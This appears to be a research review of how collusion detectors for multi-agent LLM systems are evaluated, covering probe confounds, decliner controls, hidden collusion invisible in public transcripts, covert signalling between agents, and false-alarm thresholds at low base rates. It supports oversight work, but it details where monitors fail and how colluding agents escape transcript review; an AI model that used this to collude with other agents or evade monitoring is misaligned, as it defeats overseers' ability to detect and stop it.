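In the published tests of activation detectors for collusion, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent had one, so a detector that only recognised the instruction would have scored perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark on which that shortcut fails. Its two tasks are the committee vote, with the 50 cases from NARCBench, and a code review in which a board decides whether to accept a flawed software change. They report 1,476 code-review episodes and 2,500 committee episodes, although the types of committee episode they list add up to 4,300.

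| Agents in the committee task | What they receive | Episodes | Shortcut that fails on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders | A secret instruction to push the worse option, and a private channel | 1,000 | |
| Ordinary honest agents | Nothing extra | 700 | |
| Honest coordinators | An extra instruction with an honest motive, and a private channel | 600 | Flagging private talk or any extra instruction |
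| Decliners | The colluders' instruction and channel, plus a sentence saying they have decided to refuse | 300 | Flagging the instruction to collude |
| Open advocates | A preference they may disclose, or a public note about costs that favours the worse option | 300 | Flagging support for the worse option |
| Lone deceivers | The colluders' instruction, but to act alone | 300 | Flagging deception by a single agent |
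| Free choosers | The colluders' instruction, plus a sentence saying the choice is theirs | 900 | Flagging the prompt and not the choice |

In a further 200 episodes, agents had a free choice about honest coordination. The main test compares the 1,000 collusion attempts with 1,900 episodes of ordinary honest agents, honest coordinators, decliners and open advocates. Each extra instruction has five wordings, and Mohsin and Rahman scored every episode with a probe trained on other scenarios and wordings, so a probe could not succeed by memorising phrases. They also let the number of colluders vary from one upwards, so some of the 1,000 attempts involve a single agent and would not count as collusion under the earlier coding rule, which requires at least two.

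### Detectors that see the result

Mohsin and Rahman call an attempt successful when every colluder votes for the worse option, so anyone who scores an episode after the vote can find successful collusion from the votes alone. A rule that flags any episode in which somebody voted for the worse option reaches an AUROC of 0.990 without reading any messages, but it detects nothing before the vote. Language models that read the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it, so much of their apparent skill came from seeing the votes.

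Operators could rarely use this rule in a working system because they usually don't know which option the colluders want. How much the rule inflates test results depends on the task. In code review, honest boards also accept some of the flawed changes, so the rule has an AUROC of 0.98 but catches only 15% of collusion when the false-positive rate is limited to 1%.

Scoring before the vote removes this problem, as long as the test also includes the failed attempts, which were 588 of the 1,000 here. Without them, the test would include only attempts in which the colluders did everything they had agreed to do, and those attempts are probably easier to detect.

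### Detectors that recognise the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman tested the method that Rose and colleagues published with NARCBench. They trained a probe the same way, using colluders as positive examples and the honest agents in the same episodes as negative examples. The probe had an AUROC of 0.46 when separating colluders from decliners, which is no better than guessing, and 0.60 when separating colluders from honest coordinators.

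Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. At its own threshold, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary honest agents. The original code is not public, so the rebuilt version may differ in some details. However, they had predicted that it would respond to the instruction, and had registered that prediction in advance.

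Their version of a very simple rule used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size, with no access to the text or the activations. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, not far below the 0.930 of the rebuilt AcMAS. Its AUROC fell to 0.542 when it had to separate colluders from decliners. A detector can therefore nearly solve a test that compares colluders only with agents that have no special instructions, without using anything the agents said.

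Evaluators have to report a detector's result against decliners separately, because an average over all negative episodes can hide a failure on them. Suppose a detector scores every episode that contains the instruction to collude as 1 and every other episode as 0. In the main committee test, it ranks each attempt above 1,600 of the 1,900 negative episodes and ties with the 300 that contain decliners. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (1,600 + 150) / 1,900, or about 0.92, even though it can't tell colluding from refusing.

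One remedy is to include decliners and the other honest groups among the negative examples when training the probe. This probe separated colluders from decliners perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. But the decliners' prompts contain a sentence that the colluders' prompts lack, so a probe could separate the two groups by detecting whether the instruction appears without that sentence. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and ran the same public messages through the model again, and the AUROC fell to 0.61.

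They repeated this test in three other settings. With the instruction present, the AUROC had been at least 0.999 in each. Without it, the AUROC was 0.746 on code review, 0.774 with a larger model and 0.797 with a model from a different company. They had decided in advance to count 0.75 or less as a replication, so code review passed and the two other models fell slightly short. In all of these settings, the instruction accounts for much of the separation but not all of it.

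Removing the instruction also gives the probe inputs unlike any it was trained on, which alone could lower its accuracy. Two other results don't have this problem. In 15% of the collusion episodes, an automatic check found that the colluders had neither made a private deal nor voted for the worse option. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted. And when Mohsin and Rahman ran the probe during the discussion, it usually raised the alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived.

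The main result also counts the episodes in which nobody acted as attempts that the probe should catch, even though they contain no collusion under the coding rule. They account for about 90 of the probe's roughly 860 detections. No person checked these episodes, so some of their automatic labels may be wrong.

A probe that recognises an instruction to collude could still be useful if an attacker slips one into an agent's input where the operator can't see it. The probe caught 86% of attempts, while a word-counting classifier with access to the prompts caught 49%. But an operator who can read the prompts doesn't need a probe to find an instruction, and agents that begin to collude on their own never receive one.

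### Detecting the decision

Agents that can choose whether to collude allow a fairer comparison, because those that join and those that refuse have the same prompt. Mohsin and Rahman trained a second probe on 674 agents that had privately agreed to collude and voted for the worse option, and 560 that had refused. On new scenarios, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98. The table compares this probe with the other detectors.

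| Detector | Colluders against ordinary honest agents | Colluders against decliners | Colluders against decliners, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published probe recipe | | 0.46 | |
| Rebuilt AcMAS | 0.930 | 0.568 | |
| Message length, position, count and group size | 0.883 | 0.542 | |
| Probe trained with decliners as negatives | | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on free choices | | 0.93 | 0.73 |

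The training data for the free-choice probe didn't include the decliners' extra sentence, so its 0.93 is more informative than the other probe's 1.00. It also kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, which shows that unfamiliar inputs alone don't explain the other probe's fall to 0.61.

This probe may not be detecting a decision, though. An agent that joins has usually said so in the private channel, and that message is part of the context that shapes its activations. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which had also agreed to something in private. Even after Mohsin and Rahman added honest coordinators to its training, the probe caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. Giving it more examples of agents that joined made little difference.

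In another experiment, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction deleted, and a second copy on honest coordinators' replies. They then gave all the agents the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents using the first copy voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while agents using the second copy or the original model never did.

Both probes recognised the colluding agents, although the probes were trained only on agents with instructions. The AUROC for separating colluding agents from the honest copy was 0.995 for the probe trained with decliners and 0.928 for the probe trained on free choices. The results were nearly as good on public messages written before any colluder had argued for the worse option. This suggests that probes can detect more than the text of an instruction.

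Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes mostly respond to a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, whether it came from a prompt or from training. Erasing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations cut the success rate from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction had no such effect, so the direction plays some part in producing the behaviour. But adding it to decliners did not make them collude. The fine-tuned copies are weaker evidence than the AUROC suggests, because a probe might respond to a style picked up from the colluders' replies. The experiment covered only ten scenarios.

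### How much the public messages reveal

Studies often report that activation probes beat monitors that read the transcript. Those monitors can only use what the agents write, and in 57% of the committee attempts no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. In code review, the figure was 52%.

To estimate how well a reader could detect collusion from the messages alone, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label which option each message supported. Its labels matched the majority view of three people on 97% of a sample of 60 messages. They then trained a classifier on every agent's public position in every round. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 5% of all collusion attempts and none of the hidden ones, in which no colluder had publicly argued for the worse option. The probe trained with decliners caught 77% of these hidden attempts.

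The 5% is an upper limit only for detectors that rely on which side each agent takes. Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a limit on what any reader of the public record could find, but in their own results, at the same false alarm rate, a word-counting classifier caught 20% of attempts and a language model that read the discussion caught 25%. Both must have used something other than stated positions, such as tone or hedging. Mohsin and Rahman didn't try the largest commercial models as readers, and those might find more.

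Most of the hidden attempts failed. About 78 of the successful attempts (19%) were hidden, compared with about 490 of the 588 failed ones. An operator who mainly wants to prevent bad decisions therefore misses less by reading only the transcript than one would expect from the 57% figure, but an operator who wants to know which agents would collude given a better chance misses a great deal. In either case, part of the probe's lead comes from its access to the instruction, which readers of the public messages don't have.

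### How far the findings apply

Mohsin and Rahman's agents ran on open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and in the main experiments they answered without a separate reasoning step. The two tasks share a structure, and one person wrote the instructions for both. The exact figures may not hold for larger models or other kinds of work.

The older tests have this problem regardless of those figures. If every colluder has the instruction and no honest agent does, we can't tell from a high score whether the detector responds to the collusion or to the instruction. That would be true even if another probe separated colluders from decliners very well.

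Tests on data that others collected gave similar results. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe, without retraining, to episodes released by Shi and colleagues, in which agents accept each other's work without being told to collude. The probe's AUROC was 0.50, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89. Rose and colleagues tried their five methods on their own runs of the same environment. Three did about as well as guessing, and the best reached 0.73. The labels in this environment are loose, which may explain some of the failure. Still, these results resemble those of the bot classifiers that did well on the datasets they were trained on and poorly on others.

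### Whether newer work answers the criticism

Rose and colleagues revised their paper in November 2026, the same month Mohsin and Rahman's appeared. The revision doesn't cite Mohsin and Rahman, and its main results include no decliners. It does discuss the concern that probes might detect the prompts rather than collusion, and describes several safeguards.

In the committee task, the instruction to collude appears only in the system prompt, which sets up an agent's role. All four agents receive the same prompt asking for the final recommendation. But this doesn't remove the instruction's influence on the activations, because an activation depends on everything the model has processed, and the system prompt is still in the context when Rose and colleagues record them.

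They also trained a control probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it could not. This is a sensible check for data-processing errors. But none of the honest agents had been instructed to collude, so the control can't show whether the main probe responds to such an instruction.

Good results on new kinds of task also don't show that a detector is reading collusion rather than a by-product of the test. In the market-manipulation task, for example, the system prompt contains the words "You are secretly coordinating with", followed by the partner's name. A probe that had learned to detect secret instructions in committee work might well detect this one too.

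Rose and colleagues discarded 14 of their 50 collusion runs because the colluders had not both voted for their assigned option or had shown no sign of coordination. They mention that some colluders found the instruction objectionable and ignored it. With one of their models, every attempt in three other task families ended in refusal or failed their checks. The runs with refusals could have helped, because those agents declined on their own, without an added sentence that a probe could detect. Discarding the failed runs also meant that the probe trained only on successful attempts, although one appendix describes activations from the discussion rounds before the final vote, which would at least not include the result.

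A detector from the same month has the same gap. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) translated activations from the middle of a model into words the model is disposed to say, and called the space of these words the J-space. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders had at least one word connected with misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their J-space, compared with 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions.

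That comparison changes the instruction, so it can't separate an agent that intends to mislead from one that has only read a request to do so. An agent about to refuse might produce many of the same words. The remorse group includes "apologies", "apologize" and "regret", and language models often begin a refusal with an apology. Molinari and Bettineschi also chose the words from those unusually common in the colluders' own J-space, which makes a large difference more likely.

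Their detector, J-PACT, needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group. If a concept takes up a fraction *z*ᵢ of agent *i*'s J-space and *z*ⱼ of agent *j*'s, the two agents share it with a strength of √(*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ). Suppose the concept "mislead" takes up 0.09 of A's J-space, 0.04 of B's, and 0.01 of both C's and D's. A and B share it with a strength of √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. A shares it with C and D at a strength of 0.03 each, and B shares it with them at 0.02 each, for an average of 0.025. The pair's score for this concept is the difference, 0.06 − 0.025 = 0.035. J-PACT averages these scores over concepts and rounds, and raises an alarm if any pair's average is high enough.

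Averaged over four models, the detector's AUROC was 0.921 on NARCBench's committee task and 0.991 on the blackjack task, but 0.519 on the six other kinds of task, where agents have different roles. Molinari and Bettineschi tested it only on NARCBench's runs with and without collusion, not on agents that declined to collude.

J-PACT doesn't use labels, but it still has this problem. It looks for signs like an instruction that two colluders share and nobody else in the group has, and two decliners would share one too. Molinari and Bettineschi point out that when J-PACT detects collusion in a committee, the pair it names is either the two colluders or the two honest agents 99% of the time. It therefore splits the group in the right place, though it can't tell which pair is colluding. But the same split also separates the agents that have the instruction from those that don't. Mohsin and Rahman's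 probe identified its colluding groups exactly, and they think this was mostly because it detected which agents had the instruction.

One of their experiments avoids the confusion. In the blackjack task, they compared hands in which the receiving agent had the same instruction and only the hidden count differed, so the instruction can't explain differences between the hands. The receiver's J-space usually matched the true count better than any other count. When they swapped the internal values for "Negative" and "HOT" (a high count), the receiver read 57% of negative hands as hot, compared with 2% before the swap and 2% when they swapped random pairs of words. This is good evidence that the receiver decodes a secret message, although J-PACT itself doesn't rely on this experiment.

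### The same difficulty with deception

Researchers who build deception detectors had already faced this kind of problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that these researchers lack examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. The paper describes three ways an apparent example can mislead.

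Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

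The model may be playing a part. One scenario in a widely used honesty test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as though it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

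The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they invited it to stop role-playing. If Gemini believed this, a detector would be right not to flag its answers as lies.

All three problems affect collusion tests. An agent told to "fabricate clinical detail where useful" on behalf of a hospital's benefactor may treat the committee as fictional. The same is true of agents that choose freely, because an agent can choose to play the villain. The fine-tuned agents in Mohsin and Rahman's experiment may have learned a habit of supporting the weaker option rather than a plan to do so with partners. Smith and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning tends to shape what a model does and not what it believes.

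Collusion is nevertheless easier to label than deception. The coding rule depends on what the agents did and whether they worked together, not on what they believed. Votes, bets and tool calls help to establish both. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents that take real actions may provide clearer evidence than models that only talk. Role-play still matters for a detector that relies on activations, because an agent that believes its victims are real may have a different internal state from one that believes it is writing a scene.

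Smith and colleagues consider using a model's written reasoning to supply the labels. An explicit statement of intent is strong evidence, but a detector tested only on agents that state their intent might only recognise the statement. They also consider collecting cases from ordinary use, but in 2025 they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has since produced transcripts, including private reasoning, of agents that worked together without being instructed to. Although they come from one incident, those transcripts are better than staged cases for testing whether a detector works without such an instruction.

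Finally, a detector trained on simple or staged cases might still work on real collusion. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out. They object that without some trustworthy examples nobody could show that it works, and that an operator would need such evidence before shutting down a group of agents because of an alarm.

### Tests to run, in order

The list puts tests that need only existing episodes before those that need new ones. An early failure makes the later results hard to interpret, so the builder should deal with it before continuing.

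1. Score every attempt before the outcome is known, including attempts that failed. If accuracy falls sharply compared with scoring afterwards, the detector was relying on the result.
2. Fit a very simple rule to the same data, using message length, speaking position or single words. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the test is too easy to show that the detector recognises collusion. The fault lies with the test, and the detector may still be good.
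3. Compare colluders with decliners, and report the result separately from other negatives. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the detector responds to receiving the instruction. The best decliners are agents that refused of their own accord, because their prompts contain no extra sentence.
4. Compare colluders with honest agents that have their own private channel and an extra instruction. If the detector flags both, it responds to private coordination, which an operator may want.
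5. Remove the instruction and the private messages from the context and score the same public messages again. A large fall means that the detector depended on the text removed, or that it can't handle the unfamiliar input. The next test helps to decide which. A monitor that reads only public messages can skip this one.
6. Give every agent the same prompt and let it choose. If agents that join and agents that refuse get similar scores, the detector responds to the prompt and not to the choice.
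7. Include agents that deceive alone. If the detector scores them as high as colluders, it detects deception or a hidden goal. That may be worth having, but it is not evidence that agents are working together.
8. Ask the agents, in separate runs, whether they find the scenario plausible, and change the facts on which a plan would depend. For example, tell a colluder that its partner has dropped out. If it carries on as before, the test may contain habit or role-play, and a good score on it may not apply to agents with real plans.
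9. If the claim is that activations reveal more than text, give the same public messages to the strongest available language models and to a trained text classifier. If they come close to the detector, the activations add little. If they do badly, find out whether the detector's advantage comes from an instruction they could not see.
10. Test the finished detector, without retraining, on episodes that another team produced, including some in which nobody ordered the collusion. Failure means either that the detector has learned the habits of the people who built its training data or that the new episodes contain a different kind of collusion. In both cases its accuracy at home can't be assumed to hold for the agents it is supposed to watch.

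## Setting the alarm threshold when collusion is rare

Even a detector that passes all of these tests can raise mostly false alarms when collusion is rare. Computer security has long had the same problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting network intruders requires a low false alarm rate as well as high recall, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that people still lack a clear idea of what counts as low.

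### Precision when one episode in 10,000 is collusive

Let π be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate. Out of *N* episodes, π*N* are collusive and the detector flags *R*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* are honest and it flags *F*(1 − π)*N* of those. Precision is true alarms divided by all alarms, so *N* cancels:

precision = *R*π / (*R*π + *F*(1 − π)).

Suppose an operator runs a million episodes, of which 100 are collusive. Nobody has measured the real rate. Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe, trained with agents that declined to collude as negative examples, caught 86% of attempts at a false positive rate of 1%. In this example, it would raise 86 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The table also shows results for a stricter threshold and for the probe trained on agents that could choose whether to collude.

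| Probe | False positive rate | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with decliners | 1% | 86% | 86 | 9,999 | 0.85% |
| Trained with decliners | 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Trained on free choices | 1% | 45% | 45 | 9,999 | 0.45% |
| Trained on free choices | 0.1% | 24% | 24 | 1,000 | 2.3% |

Half of the alarms are true when *R*π = *F*(1 − π), so recall must be 9,999 times the false positive rate here. With a recall of 70%, the false positive rate would have to be 0.007%, or 70 false alarms among 999,900 honest episodes. That is a fourteenth of the strictest rate in the table. A stricter threshold would also miss more collusion, which would lower the required rate further, to 0.005% at a recall of 50%.

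These results depend heavily on the assumed base rate. If 1,000 of the million episodes were collusive, the strongest probe's precision at the 0.1% threshold would be 41%, and with 10,000 it would be 88%. Benchmarks usually contain a far higher proportion of positive cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a precision of 97% or more for detectors of failing agents, in a test where 87% of runs had failed. If only 1% of runs failed, one of these detectors would have a precision of 6% at a false positive rate of 10%.

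The false positive rate also depends on what kinds of honest episodes an operator has. At the 1% threshold, Mohsin and Rahman's strongest probe raised 19 false alarms in 1,900 honest episodes. It flagged about 5% of the 300 episodes with decliners, or about 15 of the 19, and only about 0.25% of the other 1,600. An operator whose agents are rarely told to collude might see a rate near 0.25%, but precision in the worked case would still be only about 3%.

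### How many honest episodes a low rate requires

The results at a 0.1% false-alarm rate are based on four false alarms in 3,894 honest episodes. If those episodes are independent, four false alarms are consistent with a true rate from 0.03% to 0.26%. In the worked case, the strongest probe's precision could then be between 2.6% and 20%.

An operator who sees no false alarms in *n* independent honest episodes can be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is below 3/*n*, so establishing a lower rate takes more episodes. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

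| False positive rate to rule out | Honest episodes needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 0.007% | about 43,000 |

A single false alarm raises the bound from 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. An operator who saw two false alarms would need about 63,000 episodes to show that the false alarm rate is below 0.01%, which could still mean up to 100 false alarms in the worked case.

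Existing tests are much smaller. Rose and colleagues report that their best method caught 38% of the collusion in NARCBench's six other kinds of task at a false positive rate of 1%. But those tasks include at most 36 honest episodes, so a rate of 1% can only mean that there were no false alarms, and the true rate could be as high as 8%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) had only 23 independent safe cases for setting one monitor's threshold, too few to show that the false positive rate was even as low as 10%. Gao's procedure sets no threshold when there are too few cases, which is better than reporting zero false alarms as a success.

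The episodes must also be independent. Mohsin and Rahman's 3,894 honest episodes come from 50 scenarios, so they provide less information than 3,894 unrelated ones would. Running each scenario 600 times would produce 30,000 episodes but would provide little information about other scenarios.

Operators do have the advantage that honest episodes are plentiful in ordinary use. At the assumed base rate, a sample of 30,000 episodes would include about three collusive ones, so someone should inspect each alarm before counting it as false. The episodes should also come from the work the detector will monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold for 1% false alarms on one of their two tasks and applied it to the other, the actual rate was 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the reverse.

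### Checking an episode more than once

A monitor must check agents repeatedly to stop them before they do harm, and false alarms add up across checks just as they do across the agents in a group. If each check has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. In the worked example, the 1,000 false alarms would rise to about 19,800. Even if the extra checks caught all 100 collusive episodes, precision would be only 0.5%.

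Checks on the same episode are rarely independent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, and a probe predicted before each model call whether that call would leak it. At a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in ordinary episodes, the probe caught 82% of the leaking calls. Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls, so independent errors would have produced at least one false alarm in about 69% of them. The actual figure was 59%, because false alarms clustered in the same episodes. When Raghav made the threshold strict enough to flag about 5% of these episodes, the probe caught 26% of the episodes with a leak.

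Gao had a similar result with agents that had just read a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The monitor predicted whether an agent would obey the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and Gao set the threshold to limit false alarms on safe attempts to at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt.

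The simplest remedy is to set the threshold for whole episodes. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for a monitor that predicts whether an agent will fail at its task. It records the highest score that each successful run reached at any step, and sets the threshold so that few of those maximums exceed it. This controls the false alarm rate regardless of how the steps depend on each other. But the detector must not have been trained on these runs. A threshold that Raghav set on the probe's own training episodes flagged 29% of the refusing test episodes instead of 5%.

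A maximum misses evidence that builds up slowly, since five slightly suspicious messages count no more than one. A sequential test adds the evidence up. It tracks the probability of the observations if the agents are colluding, divided by their probability if the agents are honest. Suppose each message independently has a 30% chance of being evasive in a colluding group and a 10% chance in an honest one. The ratio starts at 1. Each evasive message multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each non-evasive message multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

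In an honest group, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so the ratio stays at 1 on average however long the test runs. Suppose the test stops whenever the ratio reaches 1/α. If more than a share α of honest groups reached it, those groups alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible. The chance that an honest group ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. To limit false alarms to 0.1% of honest episodes, the operator sets the threshold at 1,000. Seven evasive messages in a row would pass it, as would nine out of the first 20.

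This protection makes collusion harder to detect. In the example, the ratio passes 1,000 within 20 messages in only about 12% of colluding groups. An operator who waited for all 20 messages and then flagged any group with eight or more evasive ones would catch 23%, with a false positive rate still under 0.1%. The sequential test catches fewer because its threshold allows for an unlimited number of checks. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) proves that anyone who commits to a maximum number of checks can use a lower threshold. A threshold of 320 is enough for a maximum of 20 messages. It catches at least 23% of colluding groups and still lets the operator stop a group early.

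In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier for each step, but the 1/α threshold is only guaranteed for the true ratio, so they set the threshold from the highest ratios reached in separate successful runs. Rose and colleagues give a way to turn the p-value from each round into an evidence ratio, though they haven't tested it on collusion. The conversion weakens the evidence, turning a p-value of 0.001 into a ratio of about 21. Even a group that looked this suspicious in every round would need three rounds to pass 1,000, and Mohsin and Rahman's committees discuss a case for only four rounds.

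### Searching for an unknown group

Operators usually don't know which agents might be colluding. A group of *n* agents contains 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 subgroups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents and 247 for eight. The more subgroups a detector checks, the more likely it is to find something suspicious by chance, so it needs a higher threshold and will miss more collusion.

Having more suspects makes a colluder harder to catch, which is easiest to see when agents are scored individually. Suppose honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a colluder's score is 3.5 higher on average. If only one agent is under suspicion, a threshold of 3.09 limits false alarms to 0.1% and catches the colluder 66% of the time. If any of eight agents could be the colluder, the operator has to check the highest of eight scores, so the threshold must rise to 3.66 to keep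 false alarms at 0.1%. That threshold catches the colluder only 44% of the time.

Rose and colleagues treat the search over subgroups as a choice between two likelihood-ratio tests. A detector can calculate the evidence ratio for every possible subgroup and take either the highest or the average. Suppose two of eight agents collude, and the ratio for that pair is 1,000 while the ratios for the other 246 subgroups are close to zero. The average is then only about 4, and the pair's ratio would have to reach 247,000 to bring the average up to 1,000. This dilution is usually weaker in practice, because subgroups that include one of the colluders also have somewhat higher ratios. Taking the highest ratio avoids the dilution but requires a higher threshold, because the highest of 247 ratios is often large by chance.

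Mohsin and Rahman use scan statistics, which epidemiologists developed to find clusters of disease on a map. One of them compares the average score of a suspected subgroup *C* with the average of the other agents:

*S*(*C*) = (mean score in *C* − mean score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/(*n* − |*C*|)),

where |*C*| is the number of suspects. Take the same four scores as in the earlier example, 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0. Suspecting only the top agent gives (2.1 − 0.7) / √(1 + 1/3), or 1.21. Suspecting the top two gives 1.9, as before, and suspecting the top three gives 1.21 again, so the scan names the top two. For any number of suspects, the highest-scoring agents always give the largest value, so a program can sort the agents and compare *n* − 1 splits instead of every subgroup. This saves computing time but not statistical power, since the top-scoring agents in an honest group also stand out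 by chance.

With the strongest probe's scores and a false positive rate of 1%, this scan caught 76% of collusion attempts. Taking the highest single score caught 86%, and a scan based on likelihood ratios caught 85%. The highest score may have done so well because the instruction to collude raised each colluder's score so much. If the evidence were weak but spread over several agents, adding it up should work better. But the highest score identifies only one agent, while the scans can identify a whole group even when its size is unknown. An operator could therefore use the highest score to raise the alarm and a scan to decide which agents to investigate.

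### Weighing the costs

A precision of 0.85% may be acceptable if each false alarm wastes a few minutes and each missed case could lead to another attack like the one in July 2026. The threshold should therefore depend on what the alarm triggers and how much harm a missed case would do.

Choosing a threshold means weighing the extra cases a looser setting catches against the extra false alarms it raises. In the worked case, loosening the strongest probe's threshold from 0.1% to 1% catches 16 more collusive episodes and adds 8,999 false alarms, or about 560 for each extra case. This is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 560 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The average at 1% is 116 false alarms per true one, which greatly understates the burden of loosening the threshold because it includes the cases that the 0.1% threshold already catches with only about 14 false alarms each.

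If a review takes half an hour and costs $50, the 0.1% threshold is worth using when each case caught saves more than about $700. Loosening it to 1% is worthwhile only if each extra case caught saves more than about $28,000. It also raises review time from 535 hours to about 5,000, and an operator may not have enough staff for that, whatever the savings. *Structural Baselines Matter* recommends setting the threshold according to how many alarms the staff can handle. A team that could review 300 episodes out of the million would need a false positive rate below 0.03%. Mohsin and Rahman don't report recall at a threshold that strict, and they would need many more honest episodes to measure it.

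Halting agents automatically costs more than reviewing them because it interrupts honest work. At the 0.1% threshold, the operator would halt 1,000 honest groups to stop 70 colluding ones. If each mistaken halt wasted $5,000 of work, each correct halt would have to prevent more than about $71,000 of harm to make the policy worthwhile. Raghav suggests a loose threshold for sending cases to review and a much stricter one for halting an agent.

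The timing of an alarm also matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) credits a monitor only if its first alarm comes after the agent commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the harm. In the paper's prompt-injection cases, where a malicious instruction arrives through a tool, the median window between those two points is two messages. A reviewer who takes a day can investigate such a case but can't prevent the harm unless the agents wait for approval before acting.

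### A second, independent review

A loose first detector, with a slower, more accurate reviewer checking everything it flags, can raise precision without missing much more collusion. Suppose the strongest probe runs at the 1% threshold, and a reviewer confirms 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply, so the combined recall is 0.86 × 0.9, or about 77%, and the false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

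| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, 1% threshold | 86 | 9,999 | 0.85% |
| Probe alone, 0.1% threshold | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Probe at 1%, then a reviewer who confirms 1% of its false alarms | 77 | 100 | 44% |
| Probe at 1%, then a reviewer who confirms 20% of its false alarms | 77 | 2,000 | 3.7% |

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the probe's, the two together catch more collusion than the probe alone at its stricter threshold, and raise a tenth as many false alarms. In the last row, the same honest episodes tend to mislead both. The reviewer may wrongly suspect only 1% of ordinary honest episodes, but the honest episodes it receives from the probe are unusual ones. Precision is then lower than with the probe alone at its stricter threshold.

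A reviewer could easily confirm false alarms about collusion. Most of the strongest probe's false alarms came from agents that were told to collude but declined, and a reviewer who took the instruction as proof of collusion would confirm all of those. Like the people who label episodes, the reviewer needs evidence that the detector doesn't use, such as votes, tool calls or a rerun.

A second language model may make the same errors as the first, even if another company made it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine votes carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones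 (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the models may share fewer errors on clearer questions. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found that ten models gave only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones, and that errors overlapped more among the most accurate models. Neither study tested models on detecting collusion.

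A second check on the same information may add nothing. Raghav tried halting an agent only when both the probe and a text-based detector flagged the same call. With halts limited to one refusing episode in 20, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. The text detectors missed most leaks at these strict thresholds, so requiring agreement discarded leaks the probe had caught. *Agentic Security* (2026) recommends a second stage that uses a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check that the first model can't fake. Given Kohli's results, changing the provider is probably the weakest of these.

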